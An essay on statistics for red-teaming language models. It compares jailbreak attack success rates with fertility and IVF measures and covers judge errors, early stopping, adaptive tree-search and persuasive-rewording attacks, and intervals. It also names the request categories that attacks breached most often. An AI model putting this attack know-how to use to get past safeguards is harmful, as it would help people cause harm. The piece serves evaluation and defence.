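A judge that is accurate on single responses can still be badly wrong about a cumulative rate. Let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the chance that it marks a failed attempt as a success. If all of an attacker's $K$ attempts at a goal fail and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it records at least one false success has the same form as the cumulative rate:

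$$1-(1-f)^K.$$

If every attempt actually fails but the false-positive rate is 1%, as in an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the chance of recording at least one success in 50 attempts is $1-0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%. The expected per-attempt rate would be 1%, much closer to the true value of zero.

If each goal gets 50 attempts, the judge's false-positive rate must be no more than about 0.1% per attempt to keep false successes below 5% of goals. To show that it is this accurate, the judge must classify about 3,000 harmless responses without a mistake. A few hundred responses may be enough for a test with one attempt per goal, but they are far too few for 50 attempts.

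The results for the eight attacks fit this pattern. Under keyword matching, the four attacks that could produce several responses per request had an average success rate of 84%, compared with 52% for the four that produced one. Under the Qwen3 judge, the averages were 25% and 29%. Keyword matching counted a request as a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, so each extra response added another chance of a false success. However, the attacks also differed in other ways, and eight are too few to confirm the pattern.

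False positives can also hide a real improvement. Suppose that each response has a 0.1% chance of being truly harmful, and that the judge recognises 90% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The chance that it records a success for a single response is

$$0.9\times 0.001 + 0.01\times 0.999 \approx 1.09\%.$$

Over 50 responses, the recorded cumulative rate is 42.2%, while the true rate is 4.9%. If an update halves the chance of a harmful response, the true cumulative rate falls to 2.5%, but the recorded rate falls only to 40.8%. Few tests are large enough to detect that 1.4-point drop.

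Repeated attempts make up for many of a judge's missed successes on easy goals, while its false alarms keep accumulating on hard ones. If a judge misses 30% of harmful responses at random, it will still detect at least one of five harmful responses to the same request 99.8% of the time. But if the attacker reaches a goal only once, there is a 30% chance that the success will go unrecorded.

A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it misjudges one type of response, such as a request translated back into English, it may be wrong on nearly every attempt at some goals and on none at others. The cumulative rate then grows more slowly than the formula predicts, but the per-attempt rate can already be far too high.

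If a judge's error rates differ between attacks, the errors can reverse the attacks' ranking. Suppose attack A actually succeeds on 20% of attempts and attack B on 10%, and the judge correctly labels 90% of real successes for both. If it wrongly labels 2% of A's failures and 20% of B's as successes, the measured success rates will be 19.6% for A and 27% for B. More attempts would make both estimates more precise but would not correct the order.

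## What happens to the rates when attempts stop early or the attacker learns?

Testers often stop attacking a goal once an attempt succeeds, to save time and money. This changes the per-attempt rate, because easy goals then contribute few attempts and hard goals contribute many. The cumulative rate stays the same, because a goal counts as reached after one success. Couples also stop trying once they conceive, so fertility and contraception researchers faced this problem with per-attempt rates decades before red-teamers did.

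### Dividing successes by attempts

In the earlier example of 1,000 couples, half have a 30% chance of conceiving in each cycle and half have a 5% chance, so the average is 17.5%. If researchers divide total conceptions by total cycles, the result depends on how long the study runs.

| Maximum cycles per couple | Conceptions | Cycles of trying | Conceptions per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 1,000 | 17.5% |
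| 3 | 400 | 2,521 | 15.9% |
| 12 | 723 | 6,240 | 11.6% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 11,667 | 8.6% |

A couple with chance $p$ needs $1/p$ cycles on average, which is 3.3 cycles for the more fertile couples and 20 for the less fertile. With no limit, the less fertile half therefore accounts for 86% of all the cycles. For $n$ cases with chances $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the pooled rate approaches

$$\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/p_i},$$

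the harmonic mean of the chances, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. If even one case is impossible, the pooled rate falls towards zero as the attempts at it pile up.

The same thing happens in a red-teaming log. Suppose a tester stops at the first success and allows three attempts per goal on an old model but 12 on a new one. With the same mixture of chances, the pooled rate falls by about a quarter, from 15.9% to 11.6%, so the new model looks harder to attack even if the two are identical.

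Anthropic's tests with the automated attacker Shade avoid this by making all 200 attempts at every scenario. In the July test of computer use, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards. Anthropic reports that all 15 successes came in one of the 14 scenarios. If the attacker had run the same attacks but stopped at the first success in each scenario, that scenario would have contributed one success in about 13 attempts, and the others would have contributed 2,600 failures. The pooled rate would have been 0.04%, a fourteenth of the published figure.

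### The Pearl index and its replacement

The Pearl index of contraceptive failure is a pooled rate of this kind. Mauck, Dart and colleagues (2023), in *Contraceptive efficacy should primarily be measured using life table pregnancy rates*, trace it to a 1933 article by Raymond Pearl. The index is the number of pregnancies divided by the years of use, times 100, so it too falls the longer a study runs.

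Potter (1960), in *Length of the Observation Period as a Factor Affecting the Contraceptive Failure Rate*, showed how much the length of observation can change a measured failure rate. Couples in one American survey had used contraception for 45 months on average before a first pregnancy or the end of their record. Their failure rate was 14.4 pregnancies per 100 years of use. When Potter ignored data after the first 12 months, the rate for the same couples rose to 39.7. In a second survey, with shorter records, the same cut raised the rate from 25.5 to 35.7. He concluded that comparing a 12-month study with one based on complete histories was "virtually meaningless".

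If every couple had the same risk, the length of the study would not matter. *On The Person Years Concept in Epidemiology and Demography* notes that events divided by exposure would then be a sound estimate of the risk, and that the estimate would improve as the sample grew.

Life tables avoid the problem by using a separate rate for each cycle. Mauck and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented trial of 500 women.

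| Cycles of use | Pearl index | Life table: share pregnant so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 | 3.0% |
| 13 | 19.9 | 17.8% |
| 26 | 15.8 | 26.4% |

The index falls by more than half while the share of women who have become pregnant keeps rising. (Mauck and colleagues add that the index would rise if the chance of pregnancy stayed constant, but in fact it would stay level.)

By 1970, according to Potter and colleagues, researchers were increasingly using life tables instead of the Pearl index. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended the change in 1980 and again in 2007, but the agency's 2017 and 2019 draft guidance for hormonal contraceptives made the one-year Pearl index the main measure. Fixing the period removes the worst distortion because every trial then covers the same length of use, but it doesn't help with shorter trials. In a seven-cycle trial of the contraceptive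 gel Phexxi, for example, 13.7% of women became pregnant, but the Pearl index was 27.5. Mauck and colleagues want life tables to be the standard again. Two of the four work for a pharmaceutical company, Daré Bioscience, but this doesn't affect the statistical argument.

A life table works just as well on a red-teaming log that stops at the first success, with goals in place of couples and attempts in place of cycles. In the example with 30% and 5% cases, it recovers the average per-attempt chance of 17.5% and the 72% chance of success within twelve attempts.

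### Patients who leave treatment

Observation can also end without a success, which statisticians call censoring. This is common in fertility treatment, because many patients give up.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising eggs in a laboratory and placing one or more of the embryos in the womb. Clinics and national registries usually publish success rates per treatment cycle, while patients want to know their chance of having a baby at all. According to NEJM Clinician, a US study covering 2004 to 2009 found that 30% of 471,208 cycles led to a live birth, while 57% of the 246,740 women treated had one.

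Malizia, Hacker and Penzias (2009), in *Cumulative Live-Birth Rates after In Vitro Fertilization*, followed patients at a large clinic in Boston. Smith, Tilling and colleagues (2015), in *Live-Birth Rate Associated With Repeat In Vitro Fertilization Treatment Cycles*, used the register that all British clinics must report to.

| | Boston clinic | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6,164 | 156,947 |
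| Treatment cycles | 14,248 | 257,398 |
| Live births, first cycle | 24.5% | 29.5% |
| Live births, sixth cycle | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Live birth within six cycles, conservative | 51% | 46.8% |
| Live birth within six cycles, optimistic | 72% | 78.0% |

The conservative figures assume that no woman who left would have had a baby if she had continued. The optimistic figures come from an ordinary life table, which assumes that the women who left would have done as well as those who stayed. The two sets of figures are far apart because so many women left. In Boston, 17.5% of women without a baby did not return after the first cycle, and the share rose with each failed cycle, to 42% after the fifth.

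Malizia and colleagues expected the true rate to fall between the two figures. The women who left tended to be older and to have produced fewer eggs, so the optimistic figure was probably too high. But some of them may have conceived without treatment or at another clinic, and 7% of all the patients later used donor eggs or had another woman carry the pregnancy.

Smith and colleagues tried to narrow the range. From women's ages and the number of eggs collected, they estimated that about 3% of those who stopped did so because their prospects were poor. They then assumed 30%, to allow for things the register didn't record, such as smoking and body weight. This gives a rate of 65.3% after six cycles, which is a reasonable compromise, although the 30% is a judgement.

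The two studies' rates per cycle are not directly comparable either, because the Boston study counted each frozen embryo transfer as a new cycle, while the British study counted a round of ovarian stimulation and all resulting transfers as one cycle.

### Testers who give up on hard targets

A red-teamer who makes no progress on a goal may move to a more promising one. Suppose that half the goals are easy, with a 30% chance of success per attempt, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. After each attempt, the testers abandon a fifth of the hard goals they haven't yet achieved, but none of the easy ones. If they abandoned no goals, they would achieve 72% of them within twelve attempts. Counting every abandoned goal as a failure gives 59%. A life table gives 85%, because abandoning only hard goals raises the share of easy ones among those still under attack.

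The higher figure is optimistic for a patient but cautious for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because it assumes that attackers who stopped would have succeeded if they had kept going.

The true difference between two systems can fall outside the range that the two assumptions give. *Study design flaws and statistical challenges in evaluating fertility treatments* makes this point about trials in which many more patients drop out of one group than the other. Suppose testers pursue 100 goals on each of two models. On the old model, they reach 60 goals, abandon 10 and fail on 30. On the new one, they reach 45, abandon 40 and fail on 15. If abandoned goals count as failures, the cumulative rate drops from 60% on the old model to 45% on the new one. If testers would have reached the abandoned goals as often as the others, the rate rises from 67% to 75%, so the data alone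 can't show whether the new model is safer.

Even an accidental stop can skew a success rate. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models with automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests. A software bug halted one of the attacks on Claude Fable 5 after 27 of 55 types of request. The bug had nothing to do with difficulty, but it left five of the ten broad categories of request untested. A different attack, run on all the requests, succeeded on about 3.7% of those in the five categories that the halted attack had covered in full or in part, and on about 6.5% of those in the other five. The halted attack's 4.7% success rate is therefore probably too low for the whole set. Franco gave up on the halted attack for the newer Fable 5.1 because of its cost, so there is no rate for that model.

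### A second method tried after the first has failed

Testers often try a new method only on goals that an old one could not reach, so the new method is tested on a harder set. In the mixture of 30% and 5% cases, the average chance of success is 17.5% on the first attempt and 8.4% after six failures. A second method as good as the first would therefore succeed about half as often on its first try at the remaining goals.

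The opposite mistake is to credit the second method with every goal it reaches. Lynch, Simonsen and colleagues (2010), in *Cumulative pregnancy probabilities among couples with subfertility*, simulated couples who had tried for two years without conceiving and had no clear diagnosis. Without treatment, about a third of those having frequent sex conceived in the following year, as did about a fifth of those having sex less often. If a clinic treated all these couples and credited every pregnancy to the treatment, it would be counting many that would have happened anyway. Similarly, a jailbreak method that reaches 20 "impossible" goals should be compared with what the old method would have reached with the same number of extra attempts.

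Fertility researchers have argued about a related problem since the 1990s. In a parallel trial, each couple receives the same treatment throughout. In a crossover trial, couples start on one treatment, chosen at random, and those who don't conceive switch to the other. The design is popular partly because participants may benefit from more than one treatment, as Budhram, Shi and colleagues point out in *The crossover design for studies of infertility employing in-vitro fertilization*. The problem is that only couples for whom the first treatment failed receive the second.

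Hanley, Dendukuri and colleagues (2003), in *Data-analysis options for comparisons of assisted reproductive technologies*, rework an example by Norman and Daya. With the weaker treatment, 80% of couples have a 10% chance of success per cycle and 20% have a 40% chance. The stronger treatment doubles every couple's chance, and couples switch treatments after each failure.

| Cycle | Weaker treatment | Stronger treatment | Ratio |
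|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 32.0% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 11.8% | 28.6% | 2.43 |
| 3 | 11.2% | 22.4% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 10.3% | 21.6% | 2.10 |
| 5 | 10.2% | 20.4% | 2.00 |
| All five | 12.6% | 26.4% | 2.10 |

In the second cycle, the couples on the weaker treatment have just come off the stronger one, which removed most of the more fertile couples. Only 6% of those remaining are of the more fertile kind, compared with 14% of the couples now on the stronger treatment, and this difference inflates the ratio to 2.43. By the third cycle, both groups have had each treatment once and are alike again. In a parallel trial with the same couples, the ratio is too low instead, at 1.83 over five cycles.

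Real trials show a similar difference. In *Empirical evidence of bias in infertility research*, Khan, Daya and colleagues (1996) compared 17 crossover trials with 17 parallel ones and found larger effects in the crossover trials. The confidence interval for the exaggeration ran from 2% to 197%, so its size was very uncertain. Khan and colleagues advised against the crossover design, as did Daya (2003). But Cohlen and colleagues simulated both kinds of trial and judged the exaggeration too small to matter. *The effect of slow release insemination on pregnancy rates*, which itself relied on crossover studies, cites a comparison by Takada and colleagues in which the crossover design had the smallest bias and the best chance of detecting an effect. The review of flaws in fertility studies treats the question as open.

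Norman and Daya's remedy was to discard the results from even-numbered cycles. Hanley and colleagues object that this wastes data in trials that are already small. They instead correct the bias statistically, in one version by adapting the beta-geometric model, and recover a ratio of almost exactly 2 in the example. They also show that discarding the even-numbered cycles gives the right answer only if the treatment multiplies every couple's chance by the same factor.

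Hanley and colleagues say the bias is serious only if couples differ greatly in fertility and treatments differ greatly in effectiveness. They consider it almost biologically impossible for a treatment to raise a 40% chance of success to 80%. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, and harmful requests usually differ more in difficulty than couples do in fertility. The bias could therefore well be larger in red-teaming than in the trials that started the dispute.

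### Attackers who learn

Couples can get somewhat better at timing sex, but an adaptive attacker may improve a great deal. Suppose every goal has a 2% chance of success on the first attempt, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the chance on the next attempt by one percentage point. The cumulative success rate after 20 attempts is then 92%, compared with the 33% given by applying the simple formula to the first-attempt rate.

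When goals also differ in difficulty, the conditional rate can fall even while the attacker is improving. Suppose the attacker's chance on each of the 30% and 5% goals from the earlier example grows by a twentieth with each attempt. By the sixth attempt, the attacker is 28% more likely to succeed on any given goal than at the start. The conditional rate has still fallen from 17.5% to 11.2%, because most of the easy goals have already been achieved. Without learning, it would have fallen to 9.5%.

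Franco's results are the most detailed recent evidence on how quickly adaptive attacks succeed. One of the attacks was a tree search, in which an attacking model tries several versions of a request, keeps the promising ones and develops them further, for up to three steps. More than half of the successes came at the first step (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1).

In a life table of these counts, the first step succeeded on 3.2% of the requests to Fable 5, and the next two together succeeded on 3.0% of the remaining requests, or about 1.5% per step. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 4.7% to about 2.1% per step. These rates are approximate because the counts by step don't exactly match the study's totals for confirmed successes. Franco concludes that further steps help the attacker little. That is fair for this attacker, but three steps are too few to show what happens after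 50, and a human expert might learn more from each refusal than the attacking model did.

Fixed attacks did much worse. Franco put each request through six standard disguises that ignored the model's responses. On Claude Opus 4.8, these succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts, whereas the adaptive tree search succeeded on 8.5% of the requests. The first figure is a per-attempt rate and the second is cumulative over a whole search, so the roughly fifty-fold gap between them doesn't measure the difference per request. The fixed attacks' 80 successes covered at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. The tree search was at least eight times as successful per request, although it could also send more prompts.

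Anthropic's card for Opus 5 makes the same point about prompt injection, warning that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security" because a model may resist them and still fall to new ones. Shade only partly addresses this concern, because it trained on older models and someone who studied Opus 5's own responses might do better. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a contest in which outsiders would attack the new model directly.

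Adaptation also matters less against some models than others. A one-shot attack that rewords the request persuasively, without feedback, succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1, close to the tree search's 8.8%. On Fable 5, the one-shot attack succeeded on 0.4% and the tree search on 5.0%.

### Other ways attackers differ from couples

A couple has one chance a month to conceive, but an attacker can run many attempts at once, as Franco did in an attack with eight parallel streams of up to 12 rewrites each. At 1% per attempt, the 69 attempts needed for an even chance of success take nine rounds with eight streams. But the attacker can't use a failure in one stream to improve attempts running at the same moment in the others. Time to pregnancy measures both the number of attempts and the time elapsed. When attempts run in parallel, these are separate, so a cumulative rate by attempt number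 gives little indication of how soon the attack will succeed.

Attackers can also choose easy goals, and sometimes the model as well. Across tree search and persuasive rewording together, Franco's success rate on Fable 5.1 was 8.2% overall but 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, with a success rate of 26.7%, while the rate for both Fable models was at or near zero. An attacker who knows this will do far better than the average over all the requests. A couple trying to conceive can't choose their fertility in this way.

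One attacker's success can help the next. If 1,000 people each make one attempt with an independent 0.1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and that person can publish the method. Everyone else's next attempt may then be almost certain to work. Fertility models treat cases as independent, and one couple's conception doesn't change another couple's chances in this way. That assumption fails once attackers share what they find.

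Defenders can also change the rates by banning persistent attackers or retraining the model. A ban ends the attempts after a run of failures, so the hardest goals are censored in any record of real attacks. Franco suggests that safety training has largely stopped well-known disguises from working, but a new version can be stronger against some attacks and weaker against others. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the tree search's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the overall success rate of persuasive rewording rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise.

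Refusing to respond is another defence. Fable 5 gave an empty response to 44% of these attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that did get a response, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage in this attack comes mostly from refusing more often. Fertility statisticians would be wary of that comparison. Dividing births by embryo transfers can overstate the success of a treatment that makes it harder to reach a transfer, because the patients who reach one have better prospects. Similarly, the requests that Fable 5 answered may differ from those that Opus 4.8 answered. The rate over all attempts is a better measure of how often an attack works.

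### Attacking a goal again after a success

These differences limit what fertility research can predict about attackers. But red-teaming is easier to study in one respect, because a tester can keep attacking a goal after a success and measure the chance that an attempt on that goal succeeds.

In the computer-use test of Opus 5, attacks succeeded in 15 of 200 attempts (7.5%) in the one vulnerable scenario. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate per attempt was probably between about 4% and 12%. If the attacker had instead stopped at a first success on the 13th attempt, the result would have been compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 26%. Fertility researchers always have this second kind of data, because each attempt to have a child yields only one waiting time.

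Repeating attempts also removes the difficulty with crossover trials, because a tester can run both methods on every goal, even if the first succeeded. Each attempt can start with a fresh copy of the model.

Red-teaming can even separate learning from selection, which is impossible from waiting times alone. After 100 attempts, the tester can run the automated attacker in its current state on the goals it reached at the start, without the prompts that worked on them. The goals are the same, so if the attacker succeeds more often than it did the first time, it has improved. This requires a fixed target and an attacker whose state the tester can save and restore, so it wouldn't work with human experts, who can't forget how they broke a goal the first time.

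## What should a report that gives both rates contain?

If testers keep attacking a goal after a success, the most useful addition to the two rates is the number of successes at each goal. From those counts and the number of attempts per goal, readers can calculate the per-attempt rate and the cumulative rate for any smaller number of attempts. Readers also need to know what the testers counted as an attempt and as a success, and when they stopped.

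### A report on ten goals

Here is a full report on the earlier hypothetical test, in which an attacker made 20 attempts at each of ten goals. The definitions in the first two rows are invented to complete the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attempt | One query in a new conversation, not changed in response to earlier failures |
| Success | A response that gives usable help, according to a judge checked against human labels |
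| Stopping rule | 20 attempts at every goal, including after a success |
| Per-attempt rate | 20 of 200, or 10% (95% interval 1.5% to 22.5%) |
| Cumulative rate | 10% after 1 attempt, 26.6% after 5, 37.2% after 10, 50% after 20 (95% interval for the last figure 20% to 80%) |
| Conditional rate | 10% at attempt 1, 3.7% at attempt 5, 2.7% at attempt 10, 2.0% at attempt 20 |
| Successes per goal | 12, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
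| Goals never reached | 5 of 10, with 20 attempts at each |

The last row should include the number of attempts, because twenty failures in a row are compatible with a chance of success as high as 14% per attempt.

The cumulative and conditional rates in the table are calculated from the success counts by drawing stored attempts at random. This works only if the order of the attempts doesn't matter. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the tester should instead record the attempt at which each goal was first reached and build a life table.

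A fertility trial shows what the conditional rate adds. In *Increased Chance of Live Birth Following Use of Connected Ovulation Test System*, 16.4% of women who used the test had a live birth after one cycle, compared with 8.5% of the control group. After two cycles, the figures were 24.5% and 17.5%. Among women without a birth from the first cycle, about 10% in each group had one from the second (29 of 300 and 34 of 345), so the whole advantage came from the first cycle. Selection may partly explain why there was no advantage in the second. A reader who saw only the cumulative rates might think the test kept helping, because the gap between the groups barely changed, from 7.9 to 7.0 percentage points.

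If a report gives only one rate, readers usually can't calculate the other. For example, Anthropic reported a per-attempt rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in web browsing, with 100 attempts at each environment. That is an average of 1.4 successes per environment, so the attacker could have succeeded at least once in every environment or in very few.

The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, has the opposite gap. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), the card reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response, but the testers sampled five responses per prompt. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be between 0.2% and 1.2%.

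Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Correcting this later usually requires detailed logs of the results. The existing logs were not enough for their own case study, so they had to run new experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend including a baseline in which testers send the plain requests, using the same settings and collecting the same number of responses as in the attack. Comparing the attack with this baseline separates the benefit of the attack from the benefit of asking repeatedly.

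### Why intervals should resample goals

If the 200 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the per-attempt rate would be about 6% to 14%. That interval is too narrow, because 12 of the 20 successes came from a single goal, and a different set of ten goals might include none that easy, or two.

Resampling whole goals gives a better interval. The tester draws ten goals at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 results for each, and recalculates the rate. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates run from 1.5% to 22.5%. About a third of the draws leave out the easiest goal. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups this way and recommends the method for repeated answers to one question.

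*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes a formula, the clustered standard error, for the same purpose. If all attempts at a goal had the same outcome, each goal would count as a single observation. If their outcomes were unrelated, every attempt would count separately. Real tests fall in between, and Kaur measures where with the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts per goal and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes at the same goal. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative about the per-attempt rate. In the ten-goal test, $\rho$ is about 0.36 and the design effect is about 7.8, so the 200 attempts are worth about 26 independent ones.

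Even unlimited attempts at the same ten goals would estimate the per-attempt rate only as precisely as about 28 independent attempts. Making 200 attempts, two at each of 100 similar goals, would be equivalent to about 147. But that test could not measure the cumulative rate beyond two attempts, so testers have to balance the number of goals against the number of attempts at each.

Ten goals are also too few for the usual methods. The standard formula, with clustered errors, gives an interval from about −2% to 22%, although a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points and finds that they also fail when questions come in groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 groups for clustered errors, because the formula tends to understate uncertainty with fewer. Resampling ten goals probably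 understates it too, so even the interval of 1.5% to 22.5% may be too narrow.

Goals can also be related to each other. Kaur points out that test designers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that resists one prompt from a template may resist the rest. In that case, testers should resample families of goals instead of single goals.

### When no attack succeeds

Resampling can't estimate uncertainty when every result is zero, because every resample is also all zeros. For example, Anthropic found no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode across 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each.

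Suppose that a share $v$ of all such environments would give way within ten attempts. The chance that a random sample of 129 contains none of them is $(1-v)^{129}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$v = 1-0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%.$$

At 95% confidence, up to 2.3% of environments could be vulnerable. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.23%, which is ten times too low. If attacks always succeeded in the vulnerable environments, the per-attempt rate could also be as high as 2.3%.

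This limit is higher if each environment gets too few attempts to reliably expose a weakness. If each attempt in a vulnerable environment had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would miss the weakness about a third of the time, and up to 3.5% of environments could be vulnerable in this way. With a 1% chance per attempt, the limit would be 24%. More attempts per environment would bring both figures down towards 2.3%, but getting below 2.3% requires testing more environments.

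The calculation also assumes a random sample, but Anthropic describes its environments as "curated". The company selected environments where the model would always see the attack, and filled them with high-quality attacks. They are probably more dangerous than ordinary web pages, but they may not include the kinds of attack criminals will invent next. The 2.3% applies to environments chosen in the same way. As Kaur notes, a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on failures elsewhere without an assumption linking the two.

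A clean result is also uninformative if the attacks were too weak to succeed against anything. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model known to be vulnerable. Anthropic's test includes a similar check, in which the attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards.

Small tests leave wide intervals even when an attack succeeds. In the computer-use test, Opus 5 was vulnerable in one of 14 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 34%. Anthropic's tables give both rates but no intervals, and according to the notes beneath them, the best scores are highlighted without accounting for the margin of error. Readers can at least calculate an interval from the counts. Reporting such counts may be unusual, because Kaur reviewed nine developers' documents and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator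 and an exact denominator. None of the nine developers reported how strongly results for related prompts were correlated.

### Results for every variant of an attack

Many attacks have settings that the tester must choose, and papers often report only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the success rate of every variant tested, along with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best variant is from the average one:

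$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best rate} - \text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}.$$

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded.

Researchers tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests, using small models that anyone can download. One attack, PAIR, had nine variants, and the other, bijection learning, had 36.

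| Attack and model | Best variant | Average variant | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

A developer who saw only the 17% rate for Llama-3.1-8B would miss more than half of the requests on which the attack can succeed. Published tables of success rates by setting rarely show which requests the attack succeeded on in each setting, so they don't solve this problem.

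Union Coverage is a cumulative rate in which each attempt uses a different variant. Comparing it with the best variant's rate means comparing success over 36 attempts with success on one, a mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues also found in other comparisons. Some of the gap may come from the extra attempts rather than the variety. To separate the two effects, testers would also have to run the best variant 36 times, which Maple and colleagues did not do.

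The VSM depends on which variants the tester includes. In the test of bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 variants never succeeded. Leaving them out would triple the average rate to 21% and lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59, without changing the best variant or the coverage. A researcher could therefore make an attack look more consistent by dropping variants that failed. Maple and colleagues require a list of every variant tested, which is the main protection against this. The list is probably more informative than the VSM.

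### What fertility guidelines require

The POSORT guidelines, published as *Improving Reporting of Clinical Studies Using the POSEIDON Criteria*, address similar questions for fertility studies of IVF patients with a poor outlook. They define the cumulative delivery rate as the number of deliveries with a live birth per 100 treatment cycles. Each cycle includes all transfers of its fresh and frozen embryos, until one leads to a live birth or none are left. Authors must also specify whether they count every cycle started or only those in which doctors tried to collect eggs. The definition therefore covers what counts as one try, what counts as success and when to stop. The guidelines also define time to pregnancy, which authors can report in days or treatment cycles.

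This cumulative rate covers the embryos from one cycle, whereas the Boston and British IVF studies followed women over six cycles. "Cumulative" can therefore refer to different numbers of chances, as "ASR" does in red-teaming.

Studies also define success differently. The Harbin consensus on reporting infertility trials counts deliveries after 20 weeks of pregnancy, according to *Acupuncture and clomiphene for Chinese women with polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOSAct)*, a trial that used it. The French trial protocol *Endo-SOFT* counts live births from 22 weeks, and *Comparative effectiveness of GnRH antagonist, mild stimulation, and PPOS protocols* counts them from 28 weeks. The last is a good model for a methods section because it states its counting unit, its two-year follow-up and its assumption that couples who stopped treatment would not have conceived.

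The choice of denominator, already an issue with Fable 5's empty responses, can reverse a conclusion. Some fertility clinics test embryos for abnormal numbers of chromosomes (PGT-A) and transfer only the normal ones. *Real-world evidence shows no consensus on PGT-A effectiveness depending on outcome denominator* reviewed seven large studies of this testing. Every analysis per embryo transfer favoured testing, but those per cycle started or per egg collection favoured no testing, because they also count patients left with no embryo to transfer after testing. The American registry SART avoids leaving these patients out by including every attempted egg collection in its cumulative rate, even cancelled ones, as *Status of racial disparities between black and white women* explains.

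Guidelines don't guarantee good reporting. *The presence, clarity, and consistency of definitions in pregnancy outcomes* examined 1,425 infertility trials published between 2012 and 2023. Only a third reported live births, despite long-standing recommendations to do so, and many defined their outcomes ambiguously or not at all. In *Optimising Follicular Development, Pituitary Suppression, Triggering and Luteal Phase Support*, a panel of fertility specialists agreed that cumulative rates are highly informative for patients but that most studies still report rates per cycle. A red-teaming template would probably often go unused too, unless journals, regulators or customers insisted on it.

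### Objections to fuller reporting

The extra rows take little work if the testers have already made the attempts. Maple and colleagues make this argument about variants, since researchers who report the best setting must have tried others. Testers who now stop at the first success would have to make more attempts, but in the ten-goal test, stopping early would still have taken about 134 of the 200 attempts on average, because 100 went to goals that the attacker never reached. Adding goals takes more work, especially when human experts write the attacks. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even if the prompts are independent. A developer who can't run a test that large can still publish an interval that shows how uncertain a smaller test's result is.

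Longer reports may also go unread. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its author, who regularly reviews system cards, skipped parts of one that ran to 319 pages. Kaur's template would make reports even longer, with 22 fields for every category of harm. But the report on the ten goals has only eight rows, and its main result fits in a sentence: 10% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker reached five of ten goals within 20 attempts. Developers can put that sentence in the main text and the counts in a data file.

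Developers might also choose a flattering $k$, since a small $k$ makes a model look safe and a large one makes a new attack look powerful. Fertility clinics can similarly choose which success rates to advertise. *Direct-to-consumer advertising of success rates for medically assisted reproduction* found nine different live-birth measures on clinics' websites, and only one clinic gave a cumulative rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of success against the number of attempts, which leaves only the endpoint to choose. Developers could fix that endpoint in the test plans that Kaur recommends they register in advance. Endo-SOFT does this for fertility treatment. Its main outcome is the cumulative live-birth rate after up to three complete cycles, with rates per cycle and per transfer as secondary outcomes.

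The most serious objection is that detailed results could help attackers. Anthropic cites this kind of risk as a reason to limit what it discloses, and says in the Opus 5 card that it doesn't want to "call undue attention to misuse vectors". Attackers could use a table showing which requests or variants succeed most often to choose where to start. In Franco's tests, for example, one category of request succeeded more than five times as often as the average.

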